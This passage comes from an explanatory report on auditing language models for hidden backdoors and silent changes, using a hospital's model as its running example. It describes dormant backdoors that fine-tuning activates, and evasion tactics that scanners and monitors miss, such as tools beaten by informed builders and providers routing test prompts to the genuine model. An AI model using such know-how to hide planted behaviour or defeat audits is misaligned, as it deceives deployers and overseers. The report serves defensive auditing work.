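An auditor may also want to know what a backdoor does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the main directions of ΔW into words. A direction in the middle of a network does not correspond directly to words, because later layers will transform it. Their best method multiplies the direction u by a matrix J, which approximates the average effect of the remaining layers, and then by the output matrix W_U. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of every word in the vocabulary is

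W_U · J · u.

If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top of the method's list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the planted behaviour. The settings used five backdoors in one model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor was trained in two ways, making six cases, and each case also had a harder variant.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this score only as a way to compare methods, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor would not know the word and would have to recognise it in a series of word lists, most of them about ordinary changes.

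The study's controls may be its most useful contribution for auditors. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in these harmless controls. One was a set of words associated with refusing requests. The other was the trigger itself, which a trigger-finding method ranked just as high in the control because that model had learned to recognize the phrase without learning to misbehave.

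Khilar included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so the method did more than pick out unusual phrases. But a token at the top of the list is only a lead until someone types the phrase and checks the model's response. A dormant backdoor would not activate in February, so this test would miss it even if the phrase were right.

### Comparing internal activity

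*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* replaces the trusted base with any public model that the auditor believes to be clean, even one from a different family. The auditor trains this second model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a larger collection of prompts and calculates for each one

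s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the internal activity of the suspect and its imitator at layer l. Prompts with high scores may be close to the trigger.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, using a ranking score that equals 1 when the groups closest to the trigger come first. One model quoted the villain whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. For this backdoor, the formula above scored 0.48 and a variant that compares only the direction of the activity scored 0.78, while a random order would average 0.18. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, both scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method depends on the collection containing prompts similar to the trigger, which is more likely when the trigger is a topic than when it is a meaningless code. The researchers specified a few of the near-trigger groups themselves because they assumed,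 reasonably but without testing it, that any large collection would contain them.

This is one of the few tools here that the hospital's auditor could use in February, but it is unclear whether it would help against a dormant backdoor. If the trigger does not yet affect the model's internal activity, the imitator will match the suspect model as closely on the trigger as on any other prompt. If the trigger already changes that activity without changing the output, the method might find it.

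*CANARY*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests a tool for detecting a related kind of hidden effect, the influence of poisoned fine-tuning data. The tool compares the internal activity of two checkpoints and filters out differences that reflect only writing style. On four model architectures, it almost perfectly separated clean models from models fine-tuned on data with only 1% of examples poisoned, although harmful text did not appear in the models' output until that share exceeded 7.5%. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect tampering that output tests miss. The hospital's danger, however, lies in the January file rather than in poisoned training data.

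### What the hospital could run

| Tool | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | Usable on the January file? |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | Yes |
| Arazzi and Nocera | A few clean pictures, or none | No, image classifiers only |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | Any clean public language model | Yes |
| Khilar | A trusted base and at least five harmless versions of it | No |
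| Zhong and Raghunathan | A trusted base and ordinary prompts | No |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | A trusted base | No |
| *CANARY* | An earlier checkpoint | No |

In April the hospital can run the comparison tools, with the January file as the reference, to see what changed in March. This would be valuable if an intruder had altered the model on the hospital's servers, or if someone had slipped poisoned examples into the letters. But if a backdoor came with the January file, most of it is in both versions and cancels out. The March training must have changed something to activate it, and that change would remain in ΔW, but it might look like any other effect of learning to write discharge letters. None of these researchers tested such a case.

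Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the advice followed a laboratory demonstration in which the company's researchers planted a backdoor by editing stored weights directly. Such edits make large changes in a few places, while normal fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. The comparison needs few resources, and any organisation that keeps its old files can do it.

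A rule that looks for large, concentrated weight changes would miss the poisoned model in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), which was made with a little extra training and differs from the clean version by small changes spread across all the weights. Measuring how far a model has drifted from its base might work better. *SilentCall* (2026) found that poisoned models drifted further than clean models trained in the same way for the same number of steps. However, the auditor has to know the training recipe, because a longer or more aggressive run also increases the drift.

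Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to inspect the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, leading models could often pick out a poisoned language model from its weights alone, without running any code. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts at the easiest version of the task. But the leading models could not tell what the poisoned model did. In one case, OpenAI's Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that somebody had trained the model to stop early.

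ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes a critic who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this approach. That is a fair complaint about the recommendation, though the 23 of 28 figure is a start. An agent's suspicion would be a good reason to examine a model further, but its lack of suspicion would be a poor reason to approve the model.

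### An audit tested on models from the internet

Researchers built most of the models in these tests themselves. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) instead examines modified models that people had published online. An "abliterated" model is one whose tendency to refuse harmful requests has been removed. The audit shows how a comparison tool performs on models its inventor did not make, although abliteration is not a backdoor, since anyone who makes a harmful request will see the difference.

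It combines two measurements. The first is

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference),

where the gap is the difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. It is close to 1 in an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear. The other measurement is the share of the weight change that lies in a single direction,

E₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²,

averaged over several matrices. The σᵢ here are the sizes of the directions that make up ΔW, with σ₁ the largest. Removing refusals usually concentrates the change in very few directions. Some harmless edits do so too, which is why the audit needs both measurements.

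The audit caught 53 of 57 models that had lost their refusal behavior. To test it on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the threshold using some model families and applied it to another. The audit detected 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The test included only 37 harmless models, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. At the measured rate, a model-sharing site that received a thousand harmless models a week would have to review about 110 of them.

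Hurtado also tested the audit with incorrect references. Mistakenly comparing an altered model with a different clean version from the same family reduced E₁ from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But when the declared reference was itself an altered model, the audit passed both candidates tested. If an uploader declares the suspect file as its own base, ΔW is zero and no comparison detects the alteration. Hurtado concludes that the reference must come with proof of origin from its publisher, not just from whoever uploaded the model.

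The hospital could easily make this mistake without anyone deceiving it, by using its January file as a reference without ever establishing that the file is trustworthy.

### Larger models and informed opponents

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a tool's performance on small models is a poor guide to its performance on large ones. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Weight analysis worked best on smaller models when the auditor had a set of reference models.

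Khilar also cites a test of classifiers that look for poisoned LoRA additions. The chance that a classifier ranked a random poisoned addition above a random clean one fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 0.50. The threshold that worked at one size did not work at the other. Microsoft's scanner showed no similar decline up to 14 billion parameters, but the test at the largest size included only three models, all with the same backdoor.

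Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether an auditor who already knows what a backdoor does can recover its trigger. They studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In tests by Khilar, Hurtado, and Petrowitsch and colleagues, a builder who knew how a tool worked could make a model that evaded it. Methods that compare internal activity have had more hopeful results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that one attempt to evade its method could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, and *CANARY* withstood two such attempts. However, researchers who test their own defences may not find the best way around them. The undetectability theorems also rule out a tool that works against every possible builder, at least for some kinds of network.

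An auditor could use tools that fail in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that when an evasion defeated weight comparisons, their other methods could still find the backdoor, and vice versa. A builder would then have to evade both kinds of tool at once, which may be harder, though the researchers did not test whether it is possible.

### Testing an update on a copy

A dormant backdoor needs an update to activate it, so the auditor can supply one. The procedure is:

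1. Copy the model, and fine-tune the copy on data as close as possible to the owner's, with the settings the owner plans to use.
2. Do the same to a comparable model that the auditor trusts.
3. Run the same tests on both models before and after.
4. Investigate any behaviour that increases much more in the suspect than in the trusted model.

The experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues are the best evidence for this approach because they are in effect trial updates of models with known dormant behaviour. In the table, the Phi-2 model contains a planted brand name, and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama gives unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

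| Data for the trial update | Brand name, tampered Phi-2 | Unsafe answers, tampered Llama | Unsafe answers, untampered Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 51.5% | 10.6% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 82.8% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 93.0% | 19.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 43.8% | 73.6% | 8.8% |

Before any update, neither tampered model stands out. Once either is trained on programming, mathematics or biomedical questions, an auditor would need only a few dozen prompts to see that something was wrong. But an auditor who trained the Phi-2 model only on general instructions would probably have approved it, since the well-known brand name would appear about once in 200 answers and be easy to overlook. It would therefore be sensible to run trials on several kinds of data, even if the owner plans to use only one.

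It also helps to have a trusted model for comparison. A rule that flagged any model whose rate of unsafe answers more than doubled would catch the tampered Llama on every dataset, but it would also flag the untampered one after training on programming. Comparing the two models directly on that dataset shows a difference of 50 percentage points, which is large enough to tell them apart.

For the hospital, the best trial data are the discharge letters. An outside auditor may not be allowed to see patient records, but the hospital could run the trial on its own machines and share the results with the auditor. The trial would then be almost the same as the March update, except that the hospital would learn about the problem before doctors start using the model. The hospital would still have to test the final version, since planted behaviour can appear under one set of training choices and not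 another.

If the dormant behaviour also requires a secret trigger phrase, a trial update will not reveal that phrase. The obvious next step is to run a scanner on the updated copy rather than the original, because the trigger should now have an effect. None of the researchers discussed here tried this on a language model, and on image classifiers the scanners that Jin and colleagues used did poorly even after fine-tuning.

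Fine-tuning several copies of a large model takes a lot of computing. To disturb the weights with much less computing, an auditor might add small random numbers to them or quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits.

The evidence for these substitutes is indirect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* mentions earlier work in which adding noise revealed abilities that models were hiding by deliberately doing badly in tests. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which quantization activated planted behaviour, so an organisation that plans to quantize its model should test the quantized version too. But neither finding shows that noise or quantization would activate a backdoor designed to respond to fine-tuning. Misbehaviour in the disturbed copy would be an important finding, but normal behaviour is only weak evidence that fine-tuning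 would be safe.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare enough. As an illustration, suppose that 1 published model in 10,000 has a working backdoor. Nobody knows the real figure. Suppose also that a scanner detects 88% of them, roughly Microsoft's result, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a collection of a million models:

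| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The scanner flags 10,087 models, and only 88 of them have a backdoor. That is 0.87%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. The general formula is

P(backdoor | flag) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of models with a backdoor. When π is this small, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. A scanner that caught every backdoor would increase the share from 0.87% to only 0.99%, while one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would increase it to about 8%.

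The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. Testers would need to check 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models. If the rate were the 11% that Hurtado measured for a different task, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged models would have a backdoor.

A flag is still useful because it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 88. If a second tool with the same error rates examined the 10,087 flagged models, and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about 44% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. Tools that propose a trigger have a further advantage, since the auditor can type the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves, which is usually enough to confirm a working backdoor.

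A specific reason for suspicion also changes the calculation. If an informant's warning about the publisher raised the chance of a backdoor to 10%, a flag from the same scanner would raise it to about 91%.

A pass provides less information than a flag. In the illustration, 12 of the 989,913 models that pass have a backdoor, or about 1 in 82,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. That improvement applies only to backdoors the scanner can detect. If a dormant backdoor gives the scanner no signal, the scanner will flag a model that contains it no more often than a clean one, and a pass in February will not change the hospital's chance of having such a model.

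## How hosted models change after they have been audited

Most of the inspection tools above read a model's weights, which a customer who rents a model does not have. Suppose the newer model that the hospital adopts in September runs on its developer's servers. The hospital sends them text and the name of the model it wants, and gets text back. If an auditor examined that model over the summer, the hospital depends on the developer to keep it the same.

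In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou provided early evidence that hosted models change. They queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June, and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. However, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the March and June models were explicitly different versions. The comparison showed that a product can change a lot in three months, but not that a model changes while its name stays the same.

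### One audit, repeated over thirteen months

Facchini tested this more directly by repeating a fairness audit. Each request gave a language model a short pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, and the model replied with whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Each comparison used the same pitch and varied only the founder. The profiles covered two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and six universities, which gives 216 founders. Three universities were classed as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three as non-elite (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent each profile 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 requests.

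The first round, in September 2025, covered four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. In the second round, a year later, Facchini tested the only one of these still available in the same way, along with their four successors and a model from a fifth provider, Anthropic. The third round followed five weeks later and used six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests in total.

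In every round, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. The table shows the average difference in euros, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Model in September 2025 | What became of it | Gap in 2025 | Gap for the successor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | Still available in 2026, with shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google, gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
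| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host withdrew the access route used for the audit in May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral, mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Facchini could compare only gpt-4.1 under an unchanged name, and requested the same dated version with a byte-identical prompt in 2025 and 2026. The gap between elite and other founders fell from €16,950 to €12,966. In 2025, French names had an advantage over White American names of 0.30 standard deviations of the amounts, but by 2026 it was gone. The penalty for having studied in China rather than the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain by 79%.

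The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any one of these figures. The 5,400 requests in a run contain only 36 different names, and requests that share a name are not independent, so the stricter tests treat each name as a single unit. When Facchini tested all nine measured effects together this way, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.005. No single effect passed the same test after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 responses also include no record of which model answered, so its identity can only be inferred from the code that sent the requests. Ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change, because gpt-4.1 barely changed on the main effect in the five weeks between the second and third rounds.

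Between September and October 2026, the gap for Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 nearly doubled, growing by about €34,000. This may be the most striking change under a fixed name, and it did survive the correction. However, Facchini repeated each model only once, so the jump could be either a lasting change or noise.

The bias persisted in the successors. All sixteen runs with the original pitch favoured elite founders, and with six pitches the effect held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. A 2025 audit report that these models favour elite universities would still have been right a year later, but its details would have been misleading. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often,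 but the difference in amounts among funded founders fell to €9,403. A regulator who tracked only those amounts would have recorded a large improvement.

For three of the four pairs, the old model was tested a year before the new one, so the effect of replacing the model cannot be separated from the effect of time. The exception is OpenAI's pair, because Facchini tested both models on the same day in 2026. The successor's gap was about €12,000 larger, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

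### A change behind a name and a change of what it names

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers that model, for instance through new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider withdraws the model or attaches its name to another one.

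Providers document both version drift and product drift. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. These are both examples of version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which is an example of product drift. A hospital that kept requesting the older model would have received answers from the newer one, and nothing in the response would have revealed the switch.

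How much of an audit to repeat depends on whether the provider changed a filter or replaced the model. If only the filter changed, the weights are the same, so any earlier inspection of them still holds and an auditor could concentrate on the filter. If the model was replaced, the auditor has a new model to examine. A customer usually cannot tell which happened from outputs alone. Facchini could not determine which had affected gpt-4.1, and the providers' documents did not make this clear.

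Customers cannot count on advance notice. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models. The stated notice periods for withdrawing an established model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or legal compliance. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the providers can at any time edit the documents containing the notice periods.

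### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it changes what users experience and the provider does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. A new safety filter can therefore be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

They scored nine companies that offer their own models, using 29 questions on topics including version names, release notes, retirement policies and safety evaluations. Four further questions applied to seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models. One author scored the companies from public documents and ordinary access to the services, and recorded a source for each score. The other author checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

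The nine providers averaged 44.4% of the available points, from 21.6% for Meta to about 62% for OpenAI and Cohere. The average is hard to interpret because it adds up very different things, such as whether release notes come in a machine-readable format and whether a safety report identifies the model it describes. Individual items are more informative:

| What the provider makes public | Providers, out of nine |
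|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the exact version behind each alias | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes in the release notes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version customers can request | 1 |
| A way to match a response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

An alias is a name, such as "latest", that the provider can point at different versions of a model. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat in use for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A hospital that wrote this name into its software in the first month would have used a series of models without changing its code.

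The last two rows of the table concern a more technical problem, which is matching the model that was tested to the one customers use. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which of these produced the scores. Anthropic names a fixed version in its reports, but customers still have to trust that this version is the one answering them.

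The way a model is served also varies by host. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it as available for another 143 days. An audit of a model on one host may therefore be poor evidence about a model with the same name on another.

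A zero in this scorecard means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence. Providers may keep excellent internal records, and the scores do not measure how often silent updates happen. They do show that a customer of a hosted model has no independent way to confirm that the audited model is the one in use, and that an auditor who reads every public notice may still miss an update. Facchini's results show both problems occurring in practice, during ordinary business and with no sign of an attacker.

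Outside testing could partly make up for poor disclosure, but contracts can hinder it. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive use in terms broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Cohere, one of the most transparent companies in the scorecard, forbids benchmarking outright, as do some others.

### Comparing answers

A customer cannot tell whether a hosted model has changed by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in hardware and software affect the output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Asking a model for its name hardly helps either, because it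 might give its family but rarely its size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name.

The test by Richter and colleagues described earlier compares scores for one chosen property, such as toxicity. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. They collect answers to the same prompts from a reference model P and from the service Q. Let m(P, P) be the average number of positions at which two reference answers to a prompt contain the same token. Define m(Q, Q) in the same way for two answers from the service, and m(P, Q) for one answer from each. The distance between the models is

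m(P, P) + m(Q, Q) − 2m(P, Q).

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, while two from different sources agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

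The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration when it compared about 250 answers from each source. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular version of Meta's open-weight Llama models served by a particular company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. A customer can check for changes over time by using the service's own earlier answers as the reference.

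The test also detected fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues briefly trained a model on computer code and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. The test detected the change more than half the time, even though the passages had nothing to do with code.

When Cai and colleagues stored the weights of smaller models with 8-bit precision, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version and the rest from the original, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is the rate of false alarms. A provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method works reliably against a determined provider, and they see more promise in hardware that can attest to what it is running.

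*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which makes the audit harder for the service to recognize. It needs only one answer to each prompt. But, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor must run the reference model locally and read its internal scores for each possible token, which is impossible if the developer keeps the weights private.

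### Tracking probabilities

Some services return more than text. They also report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times at two different dates. For each of the n tokens that appear in the results, they average the log probabilities at each date, aᵢ and bᵢ, and calculate

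S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

The method has to average the numbers because they fluctuate a little between identical requests. In laboratory tests on five models, it could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for a set of algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one. This estimate is rough because rates ranged from 2.2 a year at one provider to zero at three others. OpenAI was one of the three, with 19 endpoints observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule for clean test results described earlier, that record is still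 compatible with about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the original weights are public and fixed.

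The method has two major limitations. It needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a popular gateway returned them, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. The method is also poor at detecting LoRA updates. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues showed that LoRA can still teach a model as much as full fine-tuning does.

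### Prompts on a knife edge

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and chooses it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the temperature T is a setting that controls randomness. Suppose two tokens are tied for the highest score, so that each appears half the time. An update then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 51 to 49, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes more than 99 to 1, and a handful of requests reveals the change. If one token is far ahead to begin with, a small update makes no visible difference at low temperature.

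Prompts that produce near-ties are easy to find. The researchers send each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. For most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimate that monitoring with it costs about a thirtieth as much as with other text-only methods.

An incident in 2025 shows why outside monitoring could be useful even when a provider is honest. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

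A reseller may also substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer is paying for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this with simple multiple-choice prompts, such as picking a number at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Five prompts and 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models. The test needs a trusted endpoint for comparison, usually the developer's own. If the developer replaced the model for everyone, a new comparison would miss the change because the reseller's model would still match the developer's. The test can also raise a false alarm if the reseller changes its settings but still serves the right model.

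### Change alarms and backdoors

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. Chauvin and colleagues include backdoors among the changes that a customer might want to detect, but a new graphics card could set off the same alarm. Their hourly monitoring would have produced 37 alarms to investigate, and those endpoints' customers could not have compared the old weights with the new. The closest known cases to sabotage are three incidents in 2025 in which X, the social network, ran its chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. The altered instructions affected ordinary conversations, so users could notice the changes without a secret trigger.

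The best use of an alarm is probably to prompt a closer examination. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers some guidance for that examination, based on experiments on two small open models. A single overall score would have missed a change that affected only some of the measured traits. Models that reason before answering could also pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the hospital's auditor should test both settings.

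An auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase would still be unlikely to find a backdoor. The developer's own fine-tuning of a hosted model could activate a dormant backdoor, and a change detector might well detect the fine-tuning but not the backdoor it had activated. If the detector found no change, a hospital using the model would have some evidence that it was still the one its auditor had examined, including any flaws the auditor had missed.

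## What records of a model's origin can and cannot prove

Customers of hosted models cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one that a safety evaluation covered, but the hospital's January model is a file, so its auditor can check the records that came with it. These records may show who released the file and how the publisher made it. They cannot show that the weights are free of a dormant backdoor, but they become very useful if somebody finds one.

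### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the auditor records the January file's hash in February and gets the same value in April, the file is the same. If the values differ, the auditor learns only that something changed, because editing one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

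A hash alone does not identify who released the file, so publishers can add a digital signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It works as follows:

1. The publisher lists all the files in the release, such as the weights and the configuration, with a hash of each.
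2. The publisher signs the list with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The hospital recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

If everything matches, the files came from the holder of the private key and nobody has altered them since they were signed. That holder is the publisher only if the hospital has the right public key and the publisher has kept its private key safe. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites, NGC and Kaggle, already support the format.

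Now suppose an employee of the publisher planted a dormant backdoor before the release. The publisher signs the files as usual, and the hospital checks the signature in January and finds it valid. The check worked correctly, because the files are genuine and the backdoor is part of them. A clean model would also have passed, so the result is no evidence about anything that happened before the signing.

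A valid signature rules out tampering after signing. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor added after signing, and another 1 in 10,000 contain one that was already there. Checking signatures would cut the risk from 11 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is well worth doing, but checking them more carefully would not reduce the risk further, because the remaining backdoors were present when the models were signed.

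The publisher's signature also stops being useful once the hospital changes the model. If the hospital merges its March additions into the weights, the signature no longer matches, just as it would not match a sabotaged file, so the hospital has to sign the April version itself. If it keeps its LoRA additions separate, it should sign them together with the base, which the format allows. An auditor who checks the whole list would then notice the added file, rather than being reassured because the January file still matches.

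### A reference for comparing versions

Many inspection tools compare a model with the original it was built from, so they need an authentic copy of the original. A signature can help confirm that a copy is authentic. Suppose a clinic buys a fine-tuned version of a well-known model from a small vendor. The clinic can download the original model, verify its publisher's signature and subtract the original weights from the vendor's to see what changed. If the vendor supplies an altered "original" to hide its changes, the signature check will fail.

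This works because the clinic trusts the publisher and doubts only the vendor. The hospital, which doubts the publisher, can use its signed January file as a reference for later changes, but the publisher's signature gives it no independent reason to trust the publisher.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and governments have begun to recommend a similar list for AI systems. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from all seven G7 countries jointly published minimum elements for such a list (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). These supplement the minimum elements for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

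The G7 list has 13 elements for each model, including its producer, version, hash, training methods and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned from). Separate elements cover each dataset's origin and hash. Someone other than the model's producer can write the bill, and should enter the model's hash as "unknown" if they have no access to the file. The bill's author should sign it, which shows who made the declarations but not that they are true.

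The list is voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says it is expected to change as the technology develops. The G7 group warns that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The bill can include links to known vulnerabilities, but not to a dormant backdoor that nobody has discovered. An honest publisher could complete every field without knowing that an employee had tampered with the weights.

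Bills of materials for public models are far from complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. About 73% of the bills included a licence, but only 39% named any dataset and 25% gave training settings. Just 211 contained a meaningful description of the model. This number is so low that the tool may have missed some descriptions, but an auditor relying on its output would have missed them too.

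These scores measure only whether fields are filled in, so a publisher who enters false information could score higher than one who carelessly leaves fields blank.

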